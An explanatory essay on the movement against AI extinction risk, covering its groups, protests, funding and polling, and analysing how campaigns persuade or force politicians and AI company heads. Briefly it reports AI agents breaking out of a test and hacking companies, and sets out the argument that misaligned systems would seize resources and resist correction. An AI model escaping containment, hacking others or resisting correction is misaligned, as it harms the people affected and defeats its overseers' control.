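# How a mass movement against AI extinction risk could change policy, and how forcing a decision differs from persuading

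## The movement, its aims and its size

The movement against AI extinction risk is a young and loosely connected set of campaign groups whose members think advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, and who want governments or AI companies to stop or slow its development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. That May a handful of people attended the first protest by PauseAI, a group Joep Meindertsma had started on the chat platform Discord. By the end of 2026 PauseAI and its allies could bring hundreds of people onto the streets of London, and perhaps a thousand at best.

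The campaigners fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which nobody has built yet. Their demands are about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because they expect companies to reach superintelligence by making these systems steadily more capable. A "pause" or "freeze" is a halt to that work until stated conditions are met, and the conditions differ by group.

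### Why they expect extinction, and why the building goes on

The argument starts from how companies make these systems. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting model works, but they have no reliable way to tell what it is aiming at. Its aims may match the developers' wishes in everything they tested and differ elsewhere. That is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could be far worse in a system that can plan over long periods, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. A capable system with the wrong aim would therefore have a reason to gain control and resist correction. If it were also much better than people at strategy and science, it would succeed, and people might die as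 a side effect of its plans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a version of the extinction argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marchers have their own versions. Chris, a 33-year-old who joined a London march in November 2026, admitted in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, that it all sounded like science fiction, but he still thought an AI system might wipe out human life while pursuing more power.

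People who believe AI could cause human extinction disagree widely about the odds. Soares puts the chance above 50% within a decade and wants a halt to general-purpose AI development, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing (roughly, trying to break the company's own safety methods) at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% over the same period in a post on 8 September 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reprints his post next to one by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote two days later that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down".

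These numbers are personal judgments, and nobody has a tested method for producing them. Critics also dispute particular steps of the argument. Some doubt that training will produce systems that stubbornly pursue long-term goals. Others accept the danger but expect it to appear first in weaker systems, where engineers could catch and fix it. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that some sceptics saw the September warnings as a marketing ploy or as brinkmanship between rival powers. Such motives are more plausible for a chief executive than for Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

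Even Hubinger's lower figure would make many people want the work stopped, yet he gave it while employed by one of the companies doing the work. The campaigners attribute this to competition between companies and between countries. A company with the best model can charge far more for it, as PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out, and a country in the lead expects economic and strategic power, so a politician who fully understands the danger may still not want to slow development at home. A company that stops alone gives up its position and does little to make the world safer if its rivals carry on.

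PauseAI accepts much of that reasoning. Its fullest statement of strategy is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by Matilda da Rui and the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, which dates from about June 2026. They agree that a unilateral pause is no long-term answer. They also think the people in charge are of three kinds, who need different approaches from a campaign. Some have never grasped the danger and need to be told about it. Some know about it but assume the race is inevitable, and they need a credible way for everyone to stop at once. Others know and will gamble anyway, and da Rui and Fournes expect only binding rules to stop them.

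### The groups and the jobs they have chosen

A theory of change sets out, step by step, how a group's actions are meant to lead to the outcome it wants. The groups in this movement want roughly similar outcomes, but they work on different steps.

PauseAI, a federation of national groups in more than 15 countries, campaigns among the public for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It would prefer to achieve this through a treaty, but it also describes a shortcut through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that companies use for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so stopping any one of the three would stop the industry. PauseAI mostly leaves drafting policy to others. Da Rui and Fournes see its task as organising people who already worry about AI into a body of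 voters that politicians can see and count. It stages protests mainly to show how many such people there are and how serious they are.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post doubted that the public would ever distinguish the two, and thought each would get credit and blame for what the other does. That seems right unless one of them changes its name.

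ControlAI and MIRI try to influence officials and legislators. Da Rui and Fournes class both as reformers, meaning they brief politicians and develop proposals from inside the system. MIRI spent most of its history on technical AI safety research and took up advocacy late. The Future of Life Institute funds other people's work, publishes a safety index that grades AI companies, and in 2026 ran public campaigns under names such as "Protect What's Human".

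Two smaller groups direct their protests at the companies. Stop AI, in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses civil disobedience, including blockades of OpenAI's offices. It wants a permanent ban, whereas PauseAI wants a conditional halt. Stop the AI Race asks the companies to commit to a pause if their rivals do the same.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the newcomer, Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to push for US federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Extinction is one of its themes, alongside jobs, surveillance and the climate. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for its October walkout, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. Apart from Stop the AI Race, few of the partners had started out with any interest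 in superintelligence. If they can get their own members to turn out, those memberships could be worth far more than anything PauseAI has built.

### How many people turn out

Usually the only head counts come from organisers, and several of the marches mixed people who fear extinction with people who object to AI for other reasons. Both problems applied to the march on 28 February 2026 from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people in its press release that day and called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026) gives "up to 500" without identifying who counted. A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) gives "thousands". PauseAI's figure is the best of the three, because organisers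 have little reason to undercount their own march.

Some of those 300 had come over concerns other than extinction. PauseAI had organised the day with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's current harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join PauseAI itself are much less interested in extinction than in other risks and grievances.

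In September, news that AI agents had hacked companies coincided with the public warnings from Hubinger and Coxon, and within days tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK, Foot reported. Joseph Miller, its director, told Foot that only he and one other man had attended its first protest in 2023. Campaigners repeated the warning at a protest at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September, which IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) also covered. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", but Foot's article reported the warning as a 10% chance "by the end of the decade", which is a much shorter time.

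In the United States, Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October. KQED reported that activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. Its reporter found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, a highly symbolic site, and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200. There is no particular reason to think San Francisco was typical, so the true figure could be several times higher or somewhat lower. The walkout did show that a group less than three months old could find people willing to hold a rally in dozens of places on the same day.

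PauseAI UK marched again in London on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000, but that number may well come from the organisers, since the same sentence repeats PauseAI's description of the event as its largest rally. Anadolu reported "hundreds". Either count is compatible with real growth since February, and this time the march's sole purpose was to demand a pause.

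Even the high count looks small next to September's sign-ups. If "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, at most one in twenty of them marched. Some of the rest live far from London, and marching takes much more time than signing up. But sign-ups are still a poor guide to how many people will give up a day to march.

On 5 December hundreds more people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to Mills. They should not be added to PauseAI's total, because Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised that march. The invitation, Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, is about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight rather than a pause. On the same day, PauseAI Sweden drew several hundred people to a square in Stockholm to demand a pause, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade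 i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), which relays a report by the news service Omni. That is a strong showing for a country with about a sixth of Britain's population.

The movement has grown from two people outside an office to about a thousand in under four years, and it has begun to spread beyond London. It is still tiny by the standard it sets itself. Irreplaceable cites the rally of 12 June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York to demand a nuclear freeze. The largest march for an AI pause drew about a thousand people, by a generous count.

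### Money

PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year, according to da Rui and Fournes. That understates the effort, because volunteers do most of the work, and Fournes himself worked on it full-time for two years without pay. In the months before the post, PauseAI replaced a sprawling volunteer leadership with a small paid team, and da Rui and Fournes say it now needs $300,000 a year just to survive. PauseAI would need about $1 million a year to grow as planned, including new groups in Asia, and about $3.5 million to run paid campaigns and put senior staff in key capitals. Fournes wrote in an appeal for funds that he is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years, but no one has tried funding it at that level.

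At the time of the appeal, PauseAI had enough money to last four months, until October 2026. Its finances after that are unclear. The marches in London in November and Stockholm in December show that two national groups were still active, but national groups can continue without the central team. The French group already has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. September's wave of sign-ups may well have brought in donations, but it is unknown how much, if anything, reached the central team.

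### From a march to a halt

PauseAI could not stop a training run itself, even with much more money. Da Rui and Fournes list what they think a pause requires. Public support has to be visible enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty. Experts and officials have to broadly agree that pausing is the responsible course. Several major powers have to want a pause enough that staying out looks unattractive, and the technical and legal framework has to be ready. Then, almost certainly, a shocking event has to overcome the inertia, with an organised movement already in place to respond. PauseAI offers to help with public support, political will and readiness for a shock, and leaves expert agreement and drafting the framework mostly to others. Its weakest point on its own list is probably the major powers, since it has no organised presence in Asia, including China.

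PauseAI has also given two different accounts of why politicians don't act. Its older account, *Theory of Change*, says the core problem is that politicians lack information and don't feel the danger. Da Rui and Fournes think the briefings are already good enough. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. If the older account is right, the movement mainly needs to explain itself better. If the newer one is right, the movement could persuade politicians and still get no action, because a politician risks nothing by agreeing with a campaigner but may lose a great deal by acting. Under either account, it remains to explain how a protest of a few hundred people at the gates of Downing Street could lead to a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

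## What separates persuading from forcing

PauseAI used to explain politicians' inaction by their lack of information, which calls for persuading them, but its newer explanation is that acting would be too damaging for them, which calls for forcing them.

Persuading means getting a decision-maker to act by changing what they believe or value. Forcing means getting them to act by changing the consequences they face. A decision was forced if the decision-maker would have made it even with their beliefs unchanged. A minister who reads a report on AI, becomes alarmed and introduces a bill has been persuaded. If she still thinks the alarm is overblown but introduces the bill to keep her seat, voters have forced her.

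"Beliefs" here means beliefs about the danger and the proposed measure. A threat also changes a belief, in this case the minister's belief about the next election. If that counted, every threat would be a kind of persuasion.

"Forcing" is a harsh word for some of what it covers. A promise of votes counts as forcing because it can change what someone does even if they haven't changed their mind. Most forcing is lawful and non-violent, and some politicians welcome it.

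### Sharp's four mechanisms

Scholars of protest use a finer scale. Gene Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, a short version of his 902-page study from 1973, describes four ways in which non-violent action succeeds:

- **Conversion:** the opponents come round to the campaigners' point of view and now want the same thing.
- **Accommodation:** the opponents grant the demand without fundamentally changing their minds, because they expect holding out to go worse for them. They still have a choice. They may want to get rid of a nuisance, limit their economic losses or calm dissent on their own side.
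- **Non-violent coercion:** the opponents stay in their posts and would still refuse if they could, but so many people have stopped cooperating that their refusal has no effect.
- **Disintegration:** the same process goes so far that the opponents' government or organisation falls apart, and no coherent body remains that could even accept defeat.

Persuading is Sharp's conversion, and forcing covers his other three mechanisms. The movement against extinction risk mostly needs accommodation. It wants legislators to vote for a pause and companies to obey it, which both can do without changing their minds. Coercion would mean something like the engineers at an AI company refusing to start the next training run, or a cut in the supply of chips, so that the company couldn't proceed even if its head still wanted to.

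In his book, Sharp calls conversion the least frequent of the four mechanisms. That would favour forcing, but he says the short version contains almost no historical examples, so readers can't check the ranking there. He also designed his theory for opponents willing to use violence against protesters, and a member of the European Parliament should be easier to persuade than a dictator. Martin (2013) reports in *The Politics of Gene Sharp* that activists took up Sharp's ideas enthusiastically but few academics paid them much attention. The four categories are useful for sorting cases but are much weaker evidence of how often each mechanism works.

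PauseAI is a long way from being able to coerce anyone. Sharp thinks coercion is more likely when there are very many resisters and their opponents depend on them, and OpenAI doesn't depend on a thousand marchers in London. It does depend on its researchers, and Sharp expects that skilled staff who withdraw their cooperation can have an effect far out of proportion to their numbers.

### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

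Da Rui and Fournes open their case for a mass movement by imagining a policy expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament (MEP) on the danger from frontier AI. The briefing is excellent and she more or less believes it, but she does nothing. Acting would use up political capital, start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait and see who ends up looking foolish. Her constituents are also writing to her about other issues.

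A simple model shows what is missing. A politician acts when this sum is above zero:

(believed chance that the measure averts the harm × value placed on averting it) + political reward − political cost

Persuading raises the part in brackets by changing her estimate of the chance or how much she cares. Forcing raises the reward for acting or lowers the cost. It can also mean punishing her for not acting, which has the same effect on her choice as a reward for acting.

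The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The MEP values preventing the harm at 100 points. Before the briefing, she thinks the measure has a 5% chance of preventing it, and afterwards she thinks the chance is 20%.

| Situation | Chance × value | Reward | Cost | Total | Does she act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing, no constituency | 5 | 2 | 40 | −33 | No |
| Briefing only | 20 | 2 | 40 | −18 | No |
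| Constituency only | 5 | 15 | 25 | −5 | No |
| Briefing and constituency | 20 | 15 | 25 | +10 | Yes |
| No briefing, stronger constituency | 5 | 25 | 25 | +5 | Yes |

The briefing quadruples her estimate, but that alone is far from enough to make her act. With these numbers, a constituency alone isn't enough either. A constituency here means people organised enough that she can see them, count them and expect them to remember how she treated them. She acts when she has both the briefing and a constituency. In the last row, she acts without ever having believed the expert, so that case is purely forcing.

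PauseAI's MEP already agrees, so anything that gets her to act now counts as forcing. Da Rui and Fournes describe it more gently, as changing whether she can say yes without too much political risk. They compare her to a fund manager, a job Fournes knows from his years in quantitative finance. A manager keeps clients after losing money along with the whole market, but goes broke after losing it alone. A politician who acts early on AI and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with, and a visible movement gives her others to share it with.

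A politician could care a great deal about extinction and still reasonably let her career decide her vote. One could object that human survival ought to outweigh any career, in which case the model's 100 points would be absurdly low and a well-informed politician would act whatever happened to her career. But an MEP has only one vote among 720, in a parliament that doesn't govern the countries where most frontier AI companies are based. The chance that her vote makes the difference is far below 20%, whereas she suffers the political damage whether or not the measure works.

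Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, answers a similar objection, that politicians will regulate AI because it threatens their own families. He doubts that they will see the threat clearly while AI companies are lobbying them and leading researchers still disagree about how big it is. He adds that Congress often fails to pass even popular measures when no member's re-election depends on them. Majorities of Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, for example, but it is still illegal under federal law. Such cases show that public agreement isn't enough to force Congress to act, though not that an organised campaign would have succeeded.

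There is little real evidence for the legislator who agrees but doesn't act. It is mainly Saskia Bricmont's request for more public support at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, which covers the parliamentary meeting, doesn't mention the request. It quotes Bricmont as saying that political momentum was "gathering towards a moratorium", which suggests she thought the politics were already improving, though she may well have said both.

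Brando Benifei, another MEP at the same event, helped steer the EU's AI Act through parliament. Da Rui and Fournes report that the conference did lead him to suggest extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development. Persuading can be enough when an action is easy to take, and making a suggestion is much easier than putting forward a bill, so this case fits the model too.

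### The company head who already believes it

Now take the head of an AI company who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe. He also thinks that if his company stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and the risk would fall by only one percentage point. With the same weight of 100 points, stopping alone is worth 1 point to him. Suppose he would gain 3 points in goodwill and lose 60 in revenue, staff and influence. His total is −56. (These numbers are invented as well, and the rewards and costs are now mostly commercial.)

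More evidence of danger hardly helps. If a campaigner convinced him that the danger was twice as great, and the benefit of stopping doubled with it, his total would rise only to −55. Protesters could instead try to force him to stop by making it worse for him to continue than to concede, but that would take more than 56 points of pressure. If they succeeded, the risk would fall by what he estimates to be one percentage point.

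An agreement that stops everyone at once changes the sum. Suppose he thinks a joint halt would cut the risk by 15 percentage points, and that he would lose only 10 points because his rivals would have to stop too. His total is then 15 + 3 − 10, or +8. He has learned nothing new about the danger, so by the test this is forcing, even if he had asked for the agreement himself.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, thinks stopping alone would achieve even less. He expects that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him, and that if Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. A campaign that wins over or defeats one company head may therefore gain very little, and it would have to reach all of them or governments.

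Stop the AI Race's demand for a conditional pause already allows for this problem. In the model, such a pause is easy to promise because the sacrifice begins only once the rivals have agreed. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls such demands hedged and doubts that they can rally many people.

Many people inside the companies describe their position this way. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international system that could slow development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

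Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, resembles the invented company head, but not exactly. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6–12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to taking only one on its own, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limiting the rate of progress would require coordination among companies, and then among governments.

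A joint halt wouldn't satisfy Amodei either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants a slowdown and supports legislation for one. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits and thinks people can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

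Amodei and Lifland both accept that the danger is real, but they differ over how much time safety work needs. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that getting it very low would take many years of slowdown. So there is still room to persuade Amodei, but the disagreement is a technical one about how hard the problem is, and a crowd outside his office is unlikely to settle it.

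In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) puts little weight on what company heads think. He says new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation shapes where that is. He points out that while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but commercial costs on that scale could still outweigh his sincerity.

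### Tactics that do both

A mass letter campaign is mostly forcing, even though letters contain arguments, because a legislator learns from it mostly about her next election. Da Rui and Fournes expect representatives to judge such letters mainly by their number and the effort behind them, rather than by how well people write. PauseAI has an online tool that lets a supporter email a politician in under a minute, and its French group estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails that way in one campaign. A legislator who isn't standing again offers a rough test of whether letters also persuade, because she has no votes to lose. If they still move her, they have persuaded her of something, perhaps that she owes it to her constituents to act.

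A single letter can give a group the chance to persuade an MP rather than force one. According to a comment from PauseAI's Australian group, a volunteer in Tasmania wrote to an MP and was offered a meeting. One voter is no threat to an MP, so the MP probably made the offer out of courtesy or curiosity. The volunteer asked a director of the group to attend in their place.

Threatening to vote a politician out is about the purest form of forcing, because it requires no argument about AI. But if she ignores the threat and voters remove her, they haven't forced her to do anything. They have given the decision to someone else, who may act out of conviction. Kuperman recommends this approach, with less effort spent on changing politicians' opinions and more on replacing the politicians themselves.

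Strikes force decisions by withholding work. They are among the economic methods that make up 61 of the 198 methods of non-violent action Sharp catalogued. If the cleaners at an AI company went on strike over extinction risk, the company would lose some money and its offices might go uncleaned. If its safety researchers went on strike, outsiders would also learn that people with inside knowledge were worried enough to stop work, and some might change their minds about the danger.

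"Pacing the Frontier" raised the same question without a strike. Some people in the industry saw later training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the letter, according to Fortune (2026). If they were right, it is still hard to say whether the letter persuaded the companies or pressured them. The signatories included people whom both companies would struggle to replace, which suggests pressure. But Amodei signed, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, so their leaders hardly needed forcing. The letter may also not have caused the pauses. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, and Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training. Distinguishing persuading from forcing depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise, which nobody outside the companies can tell.

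Hunger strikes are harder to classify. Some of the campaigners Sharp describes treat their own suffering as a "weapon" that breaks through an opponent's indifference, which would be conversion. Others think converting an opponent is impossible or impractical. Sharp expects conversion to be harder when the two sides have less fellow feeling. A company head might also give in only to avoid the terrible publicity of a death at the gate, which would be accommodation.

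Public shaming can both persuade people and put pressure on them, and the two effects can conflict. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended its leader's habit of publicly telling people at AI companies that their work is morally wrong. Without that, Cuba argued, people who join such companies hear mostly praise on social media. Such criticism is a moral argument, but it also reduces the social reward for taking the job. A critic in the same thread complained that highly personal attacks made it hard for others in AI safety to work with the group. Sharp lists not humiliating opponents among the things that make conversion more likely. A shaming campaign may therefore make working at an AI company less attractive while making the people who stay less willing to listen.

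The model leaves out these effects because it treats beliefs and consequences as independent. Pressure can also make people more open to an argument. Da Rui and Fournes point out that people tend to stop looking for reasons once they reach a comfortable conclusion, such as "probably true, not my problem". A legislator who can now act on AI without much political risk has less incentive to stop there, and she may end up more convinced than she was after any briefing.

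### The argument that persuasion will fail

PauseAI wants the public to be both informed and organised. *Support the Movement against AI extinction risk* (2025) argues more bluntly for forcing. Published that November on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, it calls for a mass movement to force leaders not to race to superintelligence. Its author thinks persuasion is worth trying but isn't optimistic that it will work without force.

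The argument has two main premises. The first is that unless people like the author intervene, the heads of the US AI companies, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will most likely choose to race, despite being at least vaguely aware of the risks. The second is that even a weak superintelligence, perhaps one its makers had confined rather than made trustworthy, could help someone build a permanent dictatorship, which a leader might want even though nobody wants extinction.

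The forecast has been fairly accurate about the companies. Altman and Amodei are more than vaguely aware of the risks, and their companies are still building AI. But the training pauses of 2026 and Amodei's change of mind about slowing down suggest that leaders do respond to events and arguments to some degree. If some politicians are only vaguely aware of the danger, that is also a reason to explain it to them properly before concluding that explanation doesn't work.

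Yudkowsky offers a different reason to give up on persuading company heads. He thinks the industry selects for people who don't see the difficulties, so anyone an argument could have stopped would not be running an AI company. He is more hopeful about politicians. When supporters of a proposed US ban on new data centres asked his opinion, he told them that an AI in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added limits on chip exports, and he thought his advice had plausibly played a part. But they already wanted a law, so at most he persuaded them to improve it.

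The premise about dictatorship would be a stronger reason for forcing if it were true of a particular leader. In the model, a leader who hopes to rule through AI puts a negative value on stopping it. Better evidence of AI's power would make him more eager to build it, and only the consequences could deter him. But the post doesn't identify any such leader, and a movement that assumed every official wanted to rule this way would give up on many people it could persuade.

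Most of what the post asks its readers to do is persuasion. It asks them to start social media channels, advise politicians on how to talk about AI risk and, if they are prominent enough, run for office in the United States or Britain on a promise to pause AI. The author regards the lack of such candidates as the movement's biggest bottleneck, partly because "vote for this person" is a better request than "share this video". The plan is to persuade many voters, who would then force a few leaders to act, so the movement would still need to persuade the public even if it gave up on persuading leaders.

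The post also proposes serious crimes. Its argument for forcing doesn't require them, because voters can force a politician without breaking any law. Whether an act forces someone, whether it breaks the law and whether it is violent are three separate questions. A person who trespasses to hang a banner breaks the law but may only be trying to persuade. Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's offices are unlawful attempts to force, but a blockade need not injure or endanger anyone. Whether an act is justified is a further question, which Martin Luther King and the philosopher John Rawls both wrote about.

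Violence can also be lawful. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that halts the escalation of AI, and he accepts that governments might have to enforce it with a conventional airstrike on a rogue data centre if diplomacy failed. He distinguishes this from individual violence because a state can announce its rules in advance, so that everyone knows how to avoid the strike. He also argues that individual violence wouldn't work, because an attack on one company's headquarters would leave the others running and frighten the public and politicians whose support a treaty needs.

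## How private worry becomes an organised constituency

Voters can force leaders to slow AI down only if many of them want that, and in the United States many seem to. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said so in an AP-NORC poll in late September, while 8% thought development was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same share, 63%, for February, months before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies. But this majority isn't yet a constituency, because a politician can't tell from a poll which voters will remember how she voted.

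### How much support a pause has

Someone can want AI to go slower without wanting a pause, so polls that ask about a pause are more useful. In summer 2025 the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 American adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, and asked for their view. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour, about half of them strongly, and 16% were against. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* puts support for an "immediate pause" at 64%.

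More recently, 68% of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI at all. The institute and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, both take a side in the debate, but their figures are close to Verasight's.

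Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to the same ban.

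The 82% is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The 21% may understate how many would accept a ban. The standards on offer included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so anyone who expected them to work had little reason to want a ban as well. The sample also came from online panels that people choose to join, which are less reliable than AP-NORC's randomly recruited panel.

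This result is still awkward for PauseAI, because few legislators will be choosing between a pause and nothing. The more likely alternative to a pause is a safety law that lets AI development continue, and a politician who passed one could probably satisfy many of the people who told Verasight they wanted a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, 57% said AI was moving too fast, but slightly more were optimistic about its future (44%) than pessimistic (41%).

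### How little it weighs

AI is still a low-salience issue, meaning that it weighs little in people's votes and actions, whichever side they take. Days before the November 2026 midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

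Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) implies a rough upper limit on the share of voters whose top issue is AI. In July, 28% of 1,100 likely voters named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. That leaves 16% for all other issues combined, and AI can account for only part of it.

People sound much keener on regulation when pollsters ask about AI directly. In a Fox News poll, voters saw AI regulation as urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. But it is easy for respondents to call AI regulation urgent when they don't have to rank it against other concerns, such as paying their rent.

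An issue's salience can change quickly. In Emerson's polling, threats to democracy gained ten points in one month. In a conversation published by The Argument, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that this would take a crisis.

Data centres are already part of many people's lives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults oppose new ones in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March, but that their broader views of AI have stayed stable.

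If AP-NORC's poll is right, about 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast. Probably fewer than one in ten thousand of them joined October's walkout. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, calls this the "mobilization gap". It wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It asked for about $53,000 to test which harms, from job losses to extinction, make people more likely to sign a petition or join a group. Without such results, the best evidence comes from other movements.

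### Why people who agree stay at home

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation, the free-rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a pause would be worth $10,000 to each of a million supporters, and a day's marching would cost each of them $100. If they all march and win, each gains $9,900. But if one extra marcher raises the chance of winning by only one in a million, marching is worth one cent to him, and he gets the pause anyway if the others win it. Self-interested supporters therefore stay at home.

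Olson thought large groups overcome free-riding mainly through compulsion or through benefits that only participants receive, such as a union's insurance scheme. Small groups with a lot at stake organise much more easily. A handful of AI companies and investors can each expect to gain from a friendlier Congress, and one pro-AI campaign network, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. By comparison, PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in three years.

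The calculation changes for someone who cares about everybody's safety as much as his own. A one-in-a-million chance of giving a million people $10,000 each is worth $10,000 to him, a hundred times what the march costs him. Free riding is therefore mostly a problem with self-interested supporters, and a movement's first members will probably be unusually altruistic or enjoy protesting. To grow beyond them, the movement has to offer ordinary people something for turning up. An organisation with little money can offer mostly company and a sense of being useful.

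Some people also hide opinions they believe are unpopular, as the economist Timur Kuran described in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Everyone then underestimates how many others agree, which gives them more reason to stay quiet. Kuran used this to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months, once enough people had seen others protest openly.

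Da Rui and Fournes think people hide much of their worry about AI in this way, and that a similar cascade could start once it feels safe to speak. People are hardly hiding their worry about the pace of AI, since nearly two-thirds of Americans complain about it to pollsters. The claim is more plausible for worry about extinction, which even some marchers admit sounds like science fiction, and for people whose careers depend on seeming sensible. Da Rui and Fournes often hear from volunteers in law and risk management who feel this pressure, but this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who have already joined.

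### One missing person

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on a single person. Imagine 100 people who might join a protest. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be there before they will come. One person has a threshold of 0 and will protest alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

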